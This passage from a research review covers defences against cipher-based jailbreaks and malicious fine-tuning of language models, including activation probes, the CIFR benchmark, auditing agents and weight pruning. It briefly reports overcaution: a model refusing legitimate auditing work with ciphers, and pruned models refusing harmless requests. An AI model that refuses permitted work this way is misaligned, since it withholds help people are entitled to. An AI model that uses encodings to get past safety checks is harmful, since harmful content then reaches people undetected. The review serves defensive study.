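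The probe's low figure before fine-tuning is not a serious weakness, because a model that can't read a harmful request can't do much to help with it. The probe began to work when the model learned to read the ciphers. The comparison also shows that the probe was not simply reacting to strange characters, which were present before fine-tuning too.

Other studies found a weaker signal. Li and colleagues' plaintext probes scored about 80% in their learned code, and Zhang and colleagues' probes scored 62% to 81% on look-alike characters when tested on requests outside the training data. He and colleagues' probe has more evidence to use because it draws on every layer and a whole conversation. The choice of harmless examples may also matter. In one of that study's main test sets, the harmless examples are ordinary chats, which a probe could distinguish from questions about biological weapons by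 subject alone. If the cipher test used similar examples, the 98.85% partly measures how well the probe detects the subject.

Even a probe with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe catches every harmful request but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 requests, it would flag 100 harmful and 999 harmless ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. For this reason, He and colleagues also measured how many harmful conversations their probe caught in plaintext when allowed to flag only 1% of harmless ones. It caught 36% more than an earlier probe whose AUROC was already 97.4%. They did not report this measurement for ciphers.

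Long technical conversations still caused false alarms, and He and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the probe and try to avoid it. A developer must also decide what to do when a probe flags a conversation. The developer could block the reply, pass the conversation to a slower and more accurate filter, or strengthen the model's own refusal, as memory steering does for compressed requests.

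### Protecting fine-tuning services

When a company lets customers fine-tune its models, a customer could teach a model a private code and use it to obtain harmful answers. A text filter would not flag the training data or the conversations.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) introduces the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR) for testing defences against such attacks. It contains versions of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, such as answering questions about proteins, and others that had learned to give harmful answers in a cipher. The researchers trained a single probe on activations from many of these models and tested it on three ciphers not in its training data. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each method detected.

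| Method | New letter substitution | Message hidden in ordinary-looking text | New type of cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text moderation service | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Separate Claude model | 100.0 | 80.7 | 100.0 |
| The fine-tuned model checking itself | 99.7 | 88.5 | 99.7 |
| Probe | 96.8 | 99.3 | 99.5 |

The paper's headline figure of over 99% applies to two of the three unseen ciphers. The probe outperformed the Claude model mainly on the hidden message, because the model easily detected the other two ciphers. The probe was at least 99.6% accurate on ordinary tasks, so it rarely flagged the benchmark's harmless customers.

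But the benchmark has no harmless encoded requests, so a probe that flagged every encoded message would score perfectly on the cipher tests. The researchers also told the Claude model and the self-checking model to reject encoded messages. CIFR therefore shows that a probe can detect unfamiliar ciphers on a fine-tuning service, but it doesn't show that the probe detects whether the encoded messages are harmful.

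The effect of the probe's training data fits this reading. A probe trained only on plaintext did poorly on new ciphers. Adding one family of ciphers to the training data improved it greatly, and adding more families helped a little more. The probe may have learned a representation of harm that different codes share, or it may have learned that coded text was always harmful in its training data. The probe from He and colleagues did well on five ciphers it had not seen in training, so cipher examples may not always be necessary, though its training data may have included other kinds of disguised text.

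A company that runs a fine-tuning service may only need to detect invented ciphers, because staff could review the few customers with a legitimate reason to use one.

A company can also check a fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent to do this. The agent could read the customer's training data, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, write programs and run a safety benchmark. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10. If the training data contained a cipher, the agent could work out the rule from the examples, encode the benchmark's requests and decode the replies.

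Plaintext tests can miss a model that gives harmful answers only in a code. The agent detected 19.4% of harmful fine-tuning jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate when the plaintext benchmark was its only tool, and 56.2% when it had all its tools. These rates are not specific to ciphers, because only two of the eight kinds of harmful fine-tuning in the test used codes.

The false-alarm rate is rough because Egler and colleagues audited only five harmless models, 20 times each, so 1% means one audit out of 100. Allowing no false alarms would have cut the detection rate with all tools from 56.2% to 6.2%. Cao and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal, so some alarms about "harmless" models may have been justified.

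Egler and colleagues used Sonnet instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to work with explicit ciphers. A company that wants an AI system to audit coded data may therefore have to exempt that system from some safeguards.

### Removing the capacity for harm

All the remedies so far try to make a model refuse or to detect when it doesn't. Orgad and colleagues tried to remove the weights a model needs to write harmful answers. If this works, the form of the request should matter less, because the model would have trouble producing the answer even if it interpreted the request correctly and did not refuse.

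To find these weights, they collected harmful answers and computed the loss *L*, the negative log-probability that the model assigns to each answer. Every weight *W* then gets a score:

*I*(*W*) = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*

Setting *W* to zero would change the loss by approximately −*I*(*W*). A strongly negative score therefore means that removing the weight would make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers made a second list of weights that matter for ordinary tasks, and set to zero only the weights on the first list but not the second.

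Researchers removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. This sharply reduced harmfulness in three models. When the researchers had also disabled refusal, the pruned models often produced incoherent text in response to harmful requests. Removing weights identified using one kind of harmful content, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks.

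The pruned models mostly kept their performance on ordinary tasks, and the largest drop was in following instructions. They also refused more harmless requests, including questions about financial advice. Training on a few harmful examples largely restored their ability to give harmful answers, so pruning had disrupted that ability without erasing the knowledge behind it.

The evidence on encodings is thin. Orgad and colleagues report a similar pattern in additional tests of formats that included Base64. But Llama could not decode Base64, and the two Qwen models already had low harmfulness scores in it, which left little room for pruning to show an effect.

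It is also unclear how well pruning works on encoded answers, because the researchers chose the weights using harmful answers in ordinary text. A model that decodes a request and replies in English probably needs the same weights, but one that writes directly in a code may rely partly on others. Testing a model fluent in a learned code would show whether pruning based on plaintext also reduces harmful answers in that code.

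### Which remedies depend on knowing the code

| Remedy | Does the developer need the encoding in advance? | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples in the encoding | Yes | Over-refusal and some loss of ability |
| Self-distillation | Yes, to pair coded and plain requests | Tested only on natural languages |
| Training on reasons | No, if the model decodes the request first | Apparently untested on encodings |
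| Probe on activations | No, if the model itself can read the encoding | False alarms, and attackers who adapt |
| Auditing agent | No, if it can learn the code from the customer's data | Misses many cases and covers only fine-tuning |
| Pruning | Probably not | Over-refusal, and fine-tuning reverses it |

For a known encoding, the best-tested remedy is to add training examples in that encoding. This also suits rare languages, where people need useful answers as well as refusals. For unknown codes, probes are the best-supported method so far. They rely on the model's ability to read the code, so they should keep working as models learn to read more codes.

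These remedies also differ in who controls them. A company that runs its own model can keep a probe in place and audit each fine-tuned copy. If it publishes the weights, anyone running the model can leave out the probe and skip the audit. The effects of training and pruning stay in the published weights, but further fine-tuning can weaken or undo them.
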